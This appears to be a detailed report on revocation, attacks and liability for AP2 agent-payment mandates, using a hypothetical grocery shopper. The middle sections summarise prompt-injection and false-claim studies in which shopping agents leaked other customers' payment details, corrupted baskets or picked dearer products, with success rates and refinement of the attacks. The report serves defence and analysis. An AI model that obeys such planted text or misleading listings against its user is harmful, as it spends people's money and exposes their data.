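The gap comes partly from the credential format that AP2 builds on. In *Delegate SD-JWT* (2026), Gareth Oliver of Google explains that a company that issues credentials can publish which ones it has cancelled, but an individual can't easily get that information to every shop that might check. He suggests short lifetimes and narrow conditions, and says the problem is smaller when the same entity manages both the person's credential and the agent's. His draft was due to expire on 23 October 2026 unless a newer version replaced it.

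A mandate signed by Ana's own wallet gives her better evidence in a dispute than one signed by the agent provider, but it is harder to cancel because someone else has to announce that she has withdrawn it. If the provider signs for her, it can publish the cancellation itself.

Verifiable Intent also depends heavily on expiry. Mastercard's overview lists the credential format, the conditions and the verification procedures as in scope, but not cancellation. If Ana signed her limits on 15 January and no firm acted on her cancellation, the limits would expire on 14 February under the 30-day maximum, after the agent had placed one more order.

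### Published lists of cancelled credentials

The usual way to announce a cancellation is a status list. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele) defines the version standardised by W3C, the web's standards body. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long row of zeros and cancels a credential by changing its position to one. A shop downloads the row, looks up the position written in the credential and refuses the credential if it finds a one. The row has at least 131,072 positions and compresses well because most stay at zero.

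OID4Pay, a small project for payment mandates, applies the idea to purchases. It rebuilds its list every 60 seconds, and shops and agents fetch a copy every five minutes. If Ana cancelled just after one rebuild and a shop downloaded the old list just before the next, the shop could go on accepting her mandate for about six minutes, until 12:06.

Lists leak some information. *CRSet* (2025) points out that when a shop downloads a list from the issuer's server, the issuer learns that the shop is checking one of its credentials, and that the list itself reveals each cancellation. The issuer doesn't learn which credential the shop is checking, as long as many people share the list. *ShadowPath* (2026) compares such methods and rates these lists as failing to prevent a person's visits from being linked. If Ana shows the same position to both supermarkets, they could compare records and discover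 that they share a customer. That matters less when both already have her name and address, but more for purchases she would rather keep separate.

In *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, Schrock (2026) proposes a signed statement of cancellation that anyone can verify offline, because, he says, developers are defining signed permissions for agents faster than ways to retract them. Such a statement would give Ana good proof that she had cancelled. But it protects her only if it reaches the shop, because a shop that has received no statement can't tell whether none exists or one got lost.

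A shared record could spare Ana from notifying each firm. EMVCo (2026) proposes one called "Intent Services" in its draft framework. Payment firms would use it to register a consumer's permission, look it up and keep its status current before, during and after a purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a grocery budget of 300 dollars a month, where the record could show whether the permission was still active. Ana could cancel once, and every card firm that used the service would see it. However, the record would hold a lot of information about her shopping in one place and would not cover payments from her bank account, and no firm is obliged to adopt it.

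### Short expiry or a live check

To enforce a short lifetime, each firm needs only a clock, with no list, server or message. But Ana has to renew the mandate, and the table shows how often. The last column assumes that she cancels just after signing, that every firm enforces her limits and that, except in the final row, no firm learns of the cancellation.

| Lifetime of the mandate | Signatures by 15 April | Most the agent can still spend |
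|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1 | 900 euros |
| 30 days | 3 | 300 euros |
| One week | 13 | 80 euros |
| One hour | 2,160 | 80 euros |
| Three months, with a list that shops refresh every five minutes | 1 | 80 euros |

Renewing weekly requires as many signatures from her as approving every basket, and she would learn more from approving the baskets. Renewing more often than weekly doesn't reduce the maximum, because the assistant may order only once a week, but it makes an order between the cancellation and the expiry less likely.

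Software can handle the renewals. The documentation for Ratify, a small project for agent credentials, suggests one-hour certificates that renew automatically, with a cancellation list for emergencies. If the list failed, a stolen certificate would still expire within the hour. But hourly certificates would require 2,160 signatures from Ana, so in practice a firm must hold a longer permission to renew for her. To cancel, she has to tell the firm to stop and trust it to do so. The arrangement does fail safely, since her mandate lapses if the firm's systems go down.

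If a shop checks a live cancellation list and the list is unreachable, it must either refuse valid orders or accept orders that Ana may have cancelled. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed agent mandates, the firm that enforces a mandate refuses to act once its cancellation data is older than a set limit. This works for groceries, because the assistant can try again an hour later, but less well for concert tickets, which may sell out. If the shop accepts orders during an outage instead, a thief has a reason to cause one so that a cancelled mandate still works.

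Ana's case allows a simpler solution, because each payment under her AP2 mandate needs a token from the credential provider. If she could cancel the mandate there, the provider could refuse the next token. Neither supermarket would have to download a list, and the provider would learn nothing new about her. She would still want an expiry date, in case she forgot the mandate or could no longer cancel it. Monthly renewal seems about right for groceries, since signing three times is little work.

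### Cancelling at the bank

British variable recurring payments already work much like this. The customer can cancel the permission at her bank or with the firm that sends the payment requests, and the bank then refuses further requests. These payments normally reach the shop's account within seconds, so a cancellation rarely arrives while one is in progress. Ana would have to cancel twice, since each shop has its own permission.

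The EU's Payment Services Regulation will require banks to provide a dashboard showing customers the consents they have given to outside firms. According to Finologee, a Luxembourg software company, the dashboard must show each firm's name, the account, the purpose and duration of the consent, the kinds of data and the dates on which the firm used its access. Customers can withdraw a consent there and have 48 hours to restore it. The bank must keep a record of withdrawn and expired consents for two years. It may not use the dashboard to discourage customers from using outside services or to prompt them to withdraw consent.

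This would only partly help Ana. Finologee describes the dashboard as covering access to account data. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal also covered payment initiation services that make multiple or recurring payments, which is closer to what her assistant does. Even that version would not have listed a card token held by an agent provider or a card saved at a supermarket. Under a separate provision, banks will have to let licensed firms cancel standing orders and future-dated payments through the same interface the firms use to set them up. An assistant that paid through such a firm could cancel its own scheduled transfers if Ana told it in time.

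In the United States, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, gives customers the right to stop a preauthorised transfer by telling their bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days before the scheduled date. The bank may require written confirmation within 14 days of an oral notice. Once a customer tells the bank that the payee no longer has her authorisation, the bank must block that payee's future debits under the arrangement, without waiting for the payee to stop sending them.

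The right covers debit cards and bank accounts, but not credit cards. It applies to transfers that recur at substantially regular intervals, so a weekly grocery order would probably qualify, but purchases an agent makes whenever a price drops would not. Each request also covers only one payee. If Ana were American, she could stop payments to her two supermarkets with two requests, but someone whose agent buys from many sites would have to block the agent's card or token.

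## Testing the mandate against mistakes and manipulation

Withdrawing a mandate helps Ana only once she has noticed a problem. Until then, her assistant can place an order she would never have chosen that still passes every check. Suppose that one Thursday it spends 79 euros on luxury coffee and ready meals at the first supermarket. Her credential provider has no grounds to refuse the payment, because the shop is on her list, the amount is under her ceiling, a week has passed since the last order, and the assistant has signed with the right key.

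An order like this could come from a misunderstanding, a dishonest seller or a thief. The checks in a mandate work much better against some causes than others:

| Cause | Example | What the checks can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request | It buys thirty kilos of flour | Nothing, if the order is within her limits |
| The draft mandate is wider than the request | It allows 120 euros an order, and Ana signs it | Only orders over 120 euros |
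| A page manipulates the agent | A listing falsely claims that the cheap coffee is out of stock | Orders that break a limit |
| A false merchant or agent takes part | An imitation of the supermarket takes the order | Payments to anyone not on her list, if the checker can identify the shop reliably |
| A thief steals a key | He signs orders as her assistant | Orders outside her limits |
| One mandate serves overlapping purchases | The assistant orders from both shops at once | The second order, if one firm tracks both |

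### Treating every agent as a possible attacker

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where an AI agent will read it, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. AP2's designers assume that nobody can currently prevent this, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker, including Ana's. They rely on the signed limits to keep the damage "strictly bounded" if a manipulated agent picks a bad product.

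If one firm counts Ana's orders across both shops, an assistant under an attacker's full control can spend at most 900 euros by 15 April. But that is all the money she set aside for food, and the mandate would not block bad grocery orders at any point in those three months.

The bound also depends on someone putting limits into the mandate. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, examined the two sample shopping agents that come with version 0.2. The agent for absent users fills in a list of payees and an amount limit, but the agent for users who are present leaves the limits empty. The checking code accepts an empty list, so the user's own review of the basket is the only check on what that agent chose. Some steps also happen before any limit can apply. For example, the agent requests the user's list of cards from the wallet before there is a basket,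 so no mandate covers that request.

### Honest mistakes

Visa's test of shopping trips showed that agents choose badly even when nobody interferes with them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants are for agents, notes that later tests on live websites found agents completing far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested. It adds that failures on a live site can reflect the site's shortcomings as well as the agent's, since the site may block the agent or leave out information. These figures are therefore a poor measure of how often an agent would misread "groceries".

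Under AP2, an agent that will buy in the user's absence must first repeat back its understanding of the request, and the user must confirm it. This step would catch the wrong shoe size but not the flour mistake. Ana's assistant would correctly repeat "groceries from two shops, up to 80 euros an order", and she would confirm it. The mistake happens weeks later, when the assistant reads a recipe, and she has no chance to correct it then.

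### A mandate wider than the request

The agent also drafts the limits, so a mistake or a manipulation can enter the mandate itself. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an assistant made up of several cooperating agents. A user wants one camera for at most 50 dollars and will not be present for the purchase. One agent compares the draft mandate with her request, but after a software update loosened its instructions, it accepts differences that the surrounding text seems to explain.

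The merchant claims in its terms that a 50-dollar purchase may need authorisation for up to 80 dollars, and that the payee will become clear at checkout. Its quote gives a range of 50 to 80 dollars and names no payee. The assistant's software copies the range into the draft and leaves out the payee limit. The trusted surface presents the 80-dollar limit as allowing a margin above the expected price. The user sees a plausible reason and no warning, and approves. The merchant then charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and all the signatures are valid.

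In this case, the manipulation produced the very limit that should have contained it. The researchers ran the demonstration on their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment existed, and it works only with the loosened instructions. It shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state plainly when the mandate has no payee limit, and reject a maximum above the one the user gave. To do the last of these, ordinary code must have the user's number. Ana would be safer typing 80 into a form than mentioning it in a chat, because the form passes on the number without a language model interpreting it. The clearer screen would still depend on her reading it, and the evaluation included no shoppers.

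### Text that changes the agent's choice

The first published attack on AP2 itself came in January 2026. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the protocol's first version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials. Without the instructions, no out-of-place product came first in any of 10 trials. In six of the manipulated trials, the ranking plainly contradicted what the user wanted. Separately, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. These are small samples from a single task, and ranking a product first does not mean the agent would buy it.

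Louck and colleagues went further with the unmodified sample code of version 0.2, made-up customers and a dishonest merchant. They tested three kinds of manipulation, all through the merchant's text:

- **Fetching another customer's payment details.** Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in the sample, did this in 90% of 50 trials.
- **Corrupting the basket.** In 56% of 50 trials, the same model produced a validly signed basket with an item the shop had not displayed, a changed price or a wrong total.
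- **Choosing a dearer product.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the default's successor, did this in 73% of 90 trials.

Text on a web page has to contain a command to the agent if it is to corrupt the basket or fetch someone's details, and a model can learn to ignore such commands. A merchant can get the agent to choose a more expensive product just by stating a falsehood, for example that it has discontinued the cheaper item and the expensive one replaces it. The false claim contains no command to ignore, and the resulting basket is consistent because it holds a genuine product at its displayed price.

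The rates are for attacks refined through practice. The researchers rewrote their text over three rounds against an undefended agent, and success in fetching payment details rose from 32% to 60% to 90%. A dishonest merchant could refine an attack in the same way. The false-claim attack also worked outside AP2, succeeding in 30 of 30 trials on one other agent system and 29 of 30 on another. Without the false claim, it succeeded in none of 30 trials on either system. Across ten languages, the attack succeeded in 81% of trials, including every trial in German and Spanish.

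A shopper's consumer app may be no safer. When the researchers pasted the false claim into Google's assistant, it still recommended the cheaper item in all eight trials. But when the assistant fetched a web page containing a similar claim, it followed the claim in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. A page without the claim never changed its recommendation. Google seems to filter what users type more strictly than what the assistant reads, although shopping agents get most of their information from web pages.

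Other experiments applied pressure throughout a shopping task. *AgentLAB* (2026) placed persuasive messages in search results and on product pages, and agents switched to options two to three times as expensive although their task had not changed. In one run, an agent that had seen a price of $13.71 chose an item for $49.99. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) adds pop-ups, banners and items that appear in the basket without the agent adding them. Earlier research cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* found that manipulative designs steer agents more readily than people.

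Ana's list of two supermarkets gives her some protection, because no other shop can take her money. But the list does not restrict the text inside those shops. Suppliers often write the product descriptions and customers write the reviews, so a coffee brand could add manipulative text without the supermarket's knowledge.

### Newer models

A better model ought to be harder to fool, but the results so far are mixed. Louck and colleagues gave the false-claim test to seventeen Google models and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The share of trials in which the model fell for the claim includes these results:

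| Model | Chose the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Google's newer small models did worse than its older one, and its larger models did no better than its small ones. Claude Opus 5 almost always resisted, either by declining to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checking availability with the merchant or suggesting another product. In a related test with 32 scenarios per model, Claude Opus 5 never acted on the false claim, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted on it in 3.1% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on it in all of them.

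Resistance is therefore possible, but a buyer cannot infer it from a model's age, price or general ability. Measuring it also takes care. In an early run, a length limit cut off Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies before it named a product, which made it seem to resist every attack until the researchers found the problem. Models released since these 2026 tests may do better, but Ana would still have to find out which model her assistant uses, and the agent provider can replace it at any time.

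### False merchants and false agents

A list of allowed shops works only if the checker can tell a listed shop from an imitation. AP2 leaves it to the surrounding commerce protocol to decide which agents and merchants to trust. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated an attack that uses this gap. When the shopping agent searches for a merchant, the attacker replies with a look-alike address, which the agent accepts because it compares addresses loosely. The attacker's system supports only AP2's first version, so the purchase loses the protections against reuse that version 0.2 added, although every later signature is still valid. To prevent this, the agent must compare the address exactly with a stored one and stop if they differ.

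A payment mandate may carry risk information, which under the specification comes from the trusted surface. In the sample code, however, the shopping agent can write this information itself, and no firm checks its source. A fraudster with a stolen card could therefore run their own agent, without attacking anyone else's, and have it report a low risk and claim that the cardholder had already passed an extra check. In the demonstration, the credential provider and the processor accepted these claims and skipped the check. An EU issuer that relied on the false claim would also have failed in its own duty to apply strong customer authentication. Aviv and colleagues would accept risk information only if an authorised source had signed it.

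A genuine merchant can misuse the systems it shares with others. In another demonstration, a small shop obtained payment tokens belonging to a rival's customers because the credential provider both merchants used did not record which merchant each token was for. Ana's mandate could not prevent this, because the fault lies in how the provider keeps its records.

### Stolen keys

If a thief copies the assistant's private key and Ana's open mandates, he can sign orders that look exactly like the assistant's. Her limits and the list of shops still apply, but he might have the groceries sent elsewhere. Code that restricts what the language model can sign does not help, because the thief signs on his own machine.

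The theft of an agent provider's key would be much worse. If the provider signs mandates for its users, the thief could sign new ones for every customer, with any limits. Shops and payment firms would accept them until they stopped trusting the key. If Ana's own wallet signs her mandates, a thief with the provider's key could not change her limits.

Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight of them as high. Key theft is on the list but not among the eight, partly because of how they score threats. They average a conventional severity score with ten factors specific to AI agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability, and a stolen key gains few points from those factors. Eight independent raters reproduced the severity bands in 111 of 120 cases, which suggests that others can apply the method consistently, but not that the ranking is a good guide to how much money a stolen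 key would cost.

### Overlapping purchases

An agent can buy the same thing twice by mistake. It may resend an order if the supermarket's confirmation gets lost, and an assistant made up of several agents may send two orders in parallel.

AP2's rule against reusing an open mandate fits badly with its treatment of agents as suspected attackers. The firm that runs the agent must obey the rule, but the firms that could independently stop a second order are allowed to let it through. The only safeguard on the agent's side is a requirement that its developer keep receipts for earlier attempts where the language model cannot reach them.

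In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay tested an independent check on mandates from AP2's first version by simulating attackers who reused them or redirected them to another merchant. Checking only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks. The researchers then added one test that accepts each mandate's random number only once and another that compares the merchant, agent and task with those in the mandate. Together, these tests stopped every attack and refused no honest request, with a delay of about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

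The comparison slightly favors the new checker because the old one kept no record of earlier purchases, so it could not have caught a repeat. AP2 has since tied each closed mandate to one basket. Still, the experiment undermines the objection that an independent check would be too slow for payment firms.

Even with single use, the assistant could sign two different closed mandates at the same moment, so to protect Ana, her credential provider would also have to reserve the money for each order as it arrives.

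### Checks in ordinary code

The evidence is best for defences that run outside the language model, since no wording can persuade them. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's own limits to purchases that 27 manipulated models had produced:

| What the manipulation achieved | Cases | Result with AP2's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to the attacker | 634 | The payee list rejects all |
| Price rises above the displayed price | 534 | An amount limit at the displayed price rejects all |
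| Agent picks a dearer product | 567 | A tight amount limit rejects all; a generous one lets them through |
| Basket gains an extra item at the same total | 597 | The amount limit accepts all |

Ana's amount limit is high because her baskets vary. In the price cases, the merchant charged 401.35 dollars for a product displayed at 349, a markup of 15%. The same markup would raise her first basket from 63.40 to 72.91 euros, well under her limit.

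The researchers therefore added checks that compare the basket with what the shop displayed. The checks reject an item or price that the shop did not show, a quantity above the one requested, a payee other than the displayed merchant, or a total that does not add up. In the researchers' tests, they caught every kind of corrupted basket and blocked no uncorrupted ones. The researchers also stopped the agent from naming the customer when it asks for payment details, so the wallet identifies her from her login. Google accepted the leak of payment details as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix.

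The same checks accepted all 68 baskets in which a false claim had led the agent to choose a more expensive product. They would also accept the thirty kilos of flour, because Ana never specified a quantity.

Filters that search the text for attacks are weaker. The researchers' own filter wrongly flagged 12% of honest requests in a stress test. When they had language models rewrite the instructions for corrupting a basket, 79% of the new versions got past it. An attacker may also use images instead of text. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests a GPT-5 agent with three packs of the same cola, one of which has false bestseller badges in its picture. A filter that reads only text would miss the badges because the words on the page stay the same.

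Developers can also split the agent into a part that reads untrusted text and a part that acts. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the first part can pass the second only restricted kinds of data, such as a number or a yes or no. The test case was a shopping agent with about 1.2 million products and attacks hidden in product reviews. The restriction keeps commands out but does not ensure that the values are true. If a listing falsely says the cheap coffee is out of stock, the first part can still report "in stock: no".

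Shops and payment firms need a way to test whether they have built such checks correctly. Aviv and colleagues wrote a scanner to do this, and it found 14 of 18 weaknesses in their own test systems. One weakness it missed was manipulated text reaching an assistant made of several agents, which is how the camera purchase went wrong.

### Bringing Ana back

Some bad purchases are consistent in every field, and only a person can recognise them. Louck and colleagues tested a rule that prompts the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request. It flagged all 68 baskets that had passed the other checks. For 24 honest requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it prompted the user in all 16 without a budget and in none of the 8 with one, because the rule treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount.

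The researchers conclude that a budget removes needless questions without reducing protection. That is plausible for a single product with a tight budget. Ana has allowed 80 euros for a basket that usually costs less, so the rule would never trigger a question about the 79-euro basket. Asking her about purchases above a lower threshold, such as 70 euros, would catch that basket but miss the flour at 45 euros. The budget rule also fails when the seller promotes a bad product at the lowest price, or when users approve every prompt without reading it.

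AP2 also lets the merchant and the credential provider bring the user back into the transaction in some cases. None of the three teams that attacked the protocol tested this feature, so the argument for it rests on those firms' incentives.

Those incentives favour Ana when the mistake is honest. A supermarket can see the thirty kilos of flour in the basket, and it gains little from delivering flour that she will want to send back. A shop that planted the misleading text would not call her. A cautious shop might call her every week, because her mandate names no products and so any basket could be a mistake. The credential provider has no stake in the sale, but it sees only that an approved shop is charging 45 euros.

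## Deciding who bears a wrong payment

If thirty kilos of flour arrive and nobody has called Ana back to check the order, somebody has to bear the 45-euro loss. The firm that refunds her may be able to recover the money from another firm. Under the EU's PSD2 rules, Ana claims from her own payment service provider (PSP), here her card issuer, however many other firms handled the order. The agent provider may fall outside those rules.

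### A refund claim under PSD2

Liability depends first on whether the payer consented under Article 64, in the form she agreed with her PSP. If she did, she can't get a refund under the main rules, however bad the purchase was. If she didn't, Article 71 requires her to tell the issuer without undue delay once she notices the payment, and no later than 13 months after the debit.

When Ana denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 requires the issuer to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in its accounts, and that no fault in its service affected it. A record that someone used her card or token doesn't necessarily prove that she consented, and the issuer needs further evidence to prove that she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The directive doesn't specify what would prove consent, which mattered less when the customer was usually the only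 one who could be using her phone.

Article 73 requires the issuer to refund the full amount of an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment. The issuer may withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority.

Under Article 74, the issuer can make Ana bear up to 50 euros of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. She owes nothing if she could not have detected this before the payment, or if a PSP's staff or a firm doing outsourced work for it caused the loss. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she deliberately or through gross negligence broke her duty to protect her credentials. The recitals describe gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a code beside the card where others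 can easily find it.

Article 74(2) changes this if the issuer did not require strong customer authentication (SCA). Ana then bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently, even if she was grossly negligent. This protection matters a great deal to an absent payer, because most ways of paying while she sleeps skip SCA. But Article 74 covers only unauthorised payments, so if Ana consented to the flour order, the issuer owes her nothing under that article, even if it let the order through without SCA.

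Articles 76 and 77 let a payer reclaim some payments that she did authorise. She can reclaim the full amount of a payment initiated by or through the shop if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the shop charged more than she could reasonably have expected, given her earlier spending, her contract and the circumstances. The issuer can ask her to prove that she meets these conditions. She has eight weeks from the debit to ask for a refund, and the issuer then has ten business days to pay it or explain its refusal. Her contract can exclude this right if she gave her consent directly to the issuer and, where applicable, received information about the payment at least four weeks ahead, which an assistant can't provide if it fills the basket on the day of the payment.

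### Five wrong payments

Pinsent Masons points out that somebody must establish whether an agent exceeded its authority before anyone can allocate liability. In the five cases below, Ana's assistant pays with its own token, and because she is asleep, the issuer has not required SCA.

If the credential provider mistakenly releases a token for a 95-euro order, the payment is probably unauthorised, because Ana consented only to payments of up to 80 euros. The issuer then owes her all 95 euros, not just the 15 above the limit, because Article 73 covers the amount of the transaction. Taylor Wessing reaches the same result for purchases that don't meet all the customer's criteria, and expects the PSP that enabled the agent to bear the loss. *Regulation and Compliance* describes such a payment as only "possibly" unauthorised, since no court has tested the point.

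The issuer can reply that Ana agreed to a particular form of consent. If her card contract treats a valid request with the assistant's token as her consent, the ceiling is a matter only between her and the agent provider. This argument is strong if the ceiling exists only in a chat, but it fails if the issuer received the ceiling in a signed mandate or attached it to the token. The case would therefore depend on the card contract and the setup records.

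Ana can fall back on Article 76, because her January instruction named no exact amount and 95 euros is well above both her usual basket and her ceiling. The issuer could answer that the assistant, acting as her tool, specified 95.00 euros when it placed the order. Even if her claim succeeds and the shop loses the payment, she still owes the shop for any groceries she keeps.

Ana wanted the ingredients for a recipe, but the assistant misread the quantity and ordered thirty kilos of flour. The payment is probably authorised, because it is a grocery payment of 45 euros to a shop she named. PSD2 defines a payment transaction "irrespective of any underlying obligations" between payer and payee, so it is hard to argue that her consent depended on getting the right goods. Article 76 doesn't help her either, since she normally spends more than 45 euros.

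Taylor Wessing's view gives her an argument, because it covers products that an agent buys by mistake or after a hallucination. The argument is much stronger if the order broke a condition she had set. If she had listed three kilos of flour in a mandate that her issuer accepted, she could say she never consented to pay for thirty. The wording of the mandate matters most for this argument, while the recipe and the assistant's log would show how the mistake happened, which is more useful in a claim against the agent provider. She should also be able to return unopened flour under the EU's 14-day right of withdrawal.

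**A manipulated order for 79 euros.** A listing falsely claims that the cheap coffee is out of stock, and the assistant buys luxury coffee and ready meals. If Ana had believed the listing and placed the order herself, she would have authorised the payment, and the issuer can argue that the payment is also authorised when the listing misleads her assistant. *Regulation and Compliance* instead classes payments as unauthorised when an outsider has hijacked the agent through prompt injection, and expects the PSP to refund them.

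That view is more convincing when the text contains commands than when it only misinforms the agent. If the assistant follows a stranger's commands, the stranger is choosing Ana's groceries, and she gave that choice only to the assistant. Abbasova makes a similar distinction in RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* with the example of a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account. Permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts is narrower than permission to choose who gets paid, and the rules don't settle which of these a customer grants when she sets up an agent. If the customer claimed that the bank carried out the transfer wrongly, the bank could also rely on Article 88 of PSD2, which treats a transfer to the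 account number on the order as correctly executed with respect to the payee.

Ana's money went to a shop on her list, so her case is weaker than the small business's. To win, she would need the shop's record of the listing as it was when the assistant read it, and the agent provider's log of what the assistant did next.

Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small firms whom a fraudster deceives into authorising certain bank transfers. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000. But the rules refer to someone who manipulates "a consumer", and RUSI finds no clear answer on whether they apply when the fraudster manipulates software. The scheme wouldn't cover Ana's card payment to a supermarket in any case.

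**An order after she cancelled.** Ana withdrew her mandate on 5 February, and the assistant placed another order on 12 February. The payment is unauthorised and the issuer must refund it. The issuer's best defence is that she told the wrong firm. The terms on withdrawal and proof of her message would settle this. If a customer reports theft or unauthorised use, Article 70 requires the issuer to give her, on request, the means to prove for 18 months that she reported it. No matching rule covers withdrawal of consent, so Ana should keep a copy of her message.

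A thief copies the assistant's key from the agent provider's server and orders 78 euros of wine to another address. The payment is unauthorised because Ana consented only to orders from her assistant. She shouldn't owe even the 50 euros a payer can be liable for, because she couldn't have detected a theft from someone else's server and the issuer didn't require strong customer authentication (SCA).

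The order carries the right signature and stays within Ana's limits, so the issuer may suspect that she sent the wine to a friend and regretted the expense. The delivery address, the origin of the request and complaints from the provider's other customers could help her. The best evidence would be a log from the provider without the order, but a provider that has just lost its keys may be reluctant to hand over its records.

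If Ana had given the assistant her banking password and one-time codes, the bank would have carried out SCA. Article 74(2) would then not protect her, and she might have to bear the whole loss.

### Does a signed mandate prove consent?

A valid signature on a mandate shows that someone used a particular key to sign a particular text. To prove that Ana consented, the issuer also has to show that only she could use the key, that the screen displayed the signed text, and that she hadn't withdrawn the mandate.

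Google has described AP2's mandates as "non-repudiable proof of user intent", according to *Regulation and Compliance*. That description is too strong when the payer is absent, because an absent payer approves only the limits. The agent's signature on the basket would look the same whether the order was honest, manipulated or placed by a thief. The mandate may help Ana most with the 95-euro order, because it records her 80-euro maximum.

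An issuer can't avoid the problem with a contract term that makes a signed mandate conclusive proof. Under the recitals to PSD2, terms that increase the consumer's burden of proof, or reduce the issuer's, should be void.

Banks often lack a record of what a shopper authorised, even when they can see what the agent spent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated.

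### Is the agent provider regulated?

Ana's claim against the agent provider depends partly on the provider's legal status. PSD2 offers three possibilities:

| Status | When it fits | What follows for an unauthorised payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment initiation service | The provider sends orders to Ana's bank for an account she holds there | The bank refunds Ana. If the provider is liable, it must compensate the bank at once |
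| Technical service provider | The provider supplies software, never holds her money and leaves the payment service to a licensed firm | Ana's PSP refunds her, and the provider is liable mainly under its contracts |
| Commercial agent | Ana authorises the provider to buy for her, and her money passes through it | PSD2 does not cover the provider's role in passing on the money, so Ana relies on contract and agency law |

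A payment initiation service needs a licence and has to prove that no fault occurred in its part of the payment process. Addleshaw Goddard thinks these services give Britain a strong starting position for agent payments, because they already initiate payments with the customer's explicit consent. But Ana's assistant doesn't fit the definition of such a service well, because it pays by card through the shop's checkout.

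Taylor Wessing thinks an AI company may qualify as a technical service provider if a licensed firm starts or executes the payments. It doubts that an unlicensed company could offer a complete agent payment service in the EU without such a partner. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports a similar position from the British regulator, the FCA. Some agent products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions or move money.

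A provider can avoid payment regulation by claiming to be a commercial agent, but it must have an agreement that authorises it to negotiate or conclude purchases for Ana. By relying on such an agreement, the provider comes close to admitting that it is her legal agent and owes her an agent's duties. It must also act for only one side. According to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026), the EU's new regulation will expressly bar platforms that act for both buyers and sellers from using the commercial agent exclusion. The Fine Print (2026), a blog on payments law, adds that the agreement will have to give the agent "a real scope" to negotiate or conclude the deal. A provider that takes commission from the shops it recommends could struggle to show that it acts only for Ana.

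If the provider is only a technical firm, the issuer that has refunded Ana may be left with the loss. *Regulation and Compliance* finds no rule in PSD2 that makes agent providers liable, and concludes that PSPs depend on their contracts with those providers. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because Article 92 lets a PSP recover its refund from another PSP "or an intermediary" responsible for the problem. The directive doesn't define an intermediary, so an issuer could argue that the term covers a provider whose key was stolen. Freshfields had earlier advised financial institutions not to wait for an answer and to consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract.

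Ana's own contract with the provider is unlikely to give her much. OpenAI "does not assume any liability" for purchases made with ChatGPT Wallet, according to the terms in Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). *Regulation and Compliance* adds that providers typically cap what they owe at the fees the customer has paid. Under such a cap, Ana would get nothing for her flour if her assistant were free. EU law may help her, because consumers aren't bound by standard terms that unfairly exclude liability for poor performance, but few people would go to court over 45 euros. The Payments Association reports that Britain's competition regulator has confirmed that existing consumer law applies whether people or AI systems make the decisions.

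### Chargebacks and the liability shift

Card networks have their own rules for moving losses between issuers and shops. In a chargeback, the issuer reclaims a payment from the shop's PSP and gives a reason code. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence. Visa has one code for fraud in remote payments and others for goods that never arrived or don't match their description. Mastercard's codes are similar.

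These codes fit some of Ana's cases better than others. The stolen key is a clear case of fraud, and the 95-euro order might count as a payment that the cardholder didn't authorise. *Regulation and Compliance* suggests using the code for misdescribed goods when an agent buys something the user didn't want. That seems doubtful, because the code covers goods that don't match the shop's description, rather than goods the customer didn't want. The flour and the luxury coffee both matched their descriptions. The false claim was about a different product, which Ana never bought.

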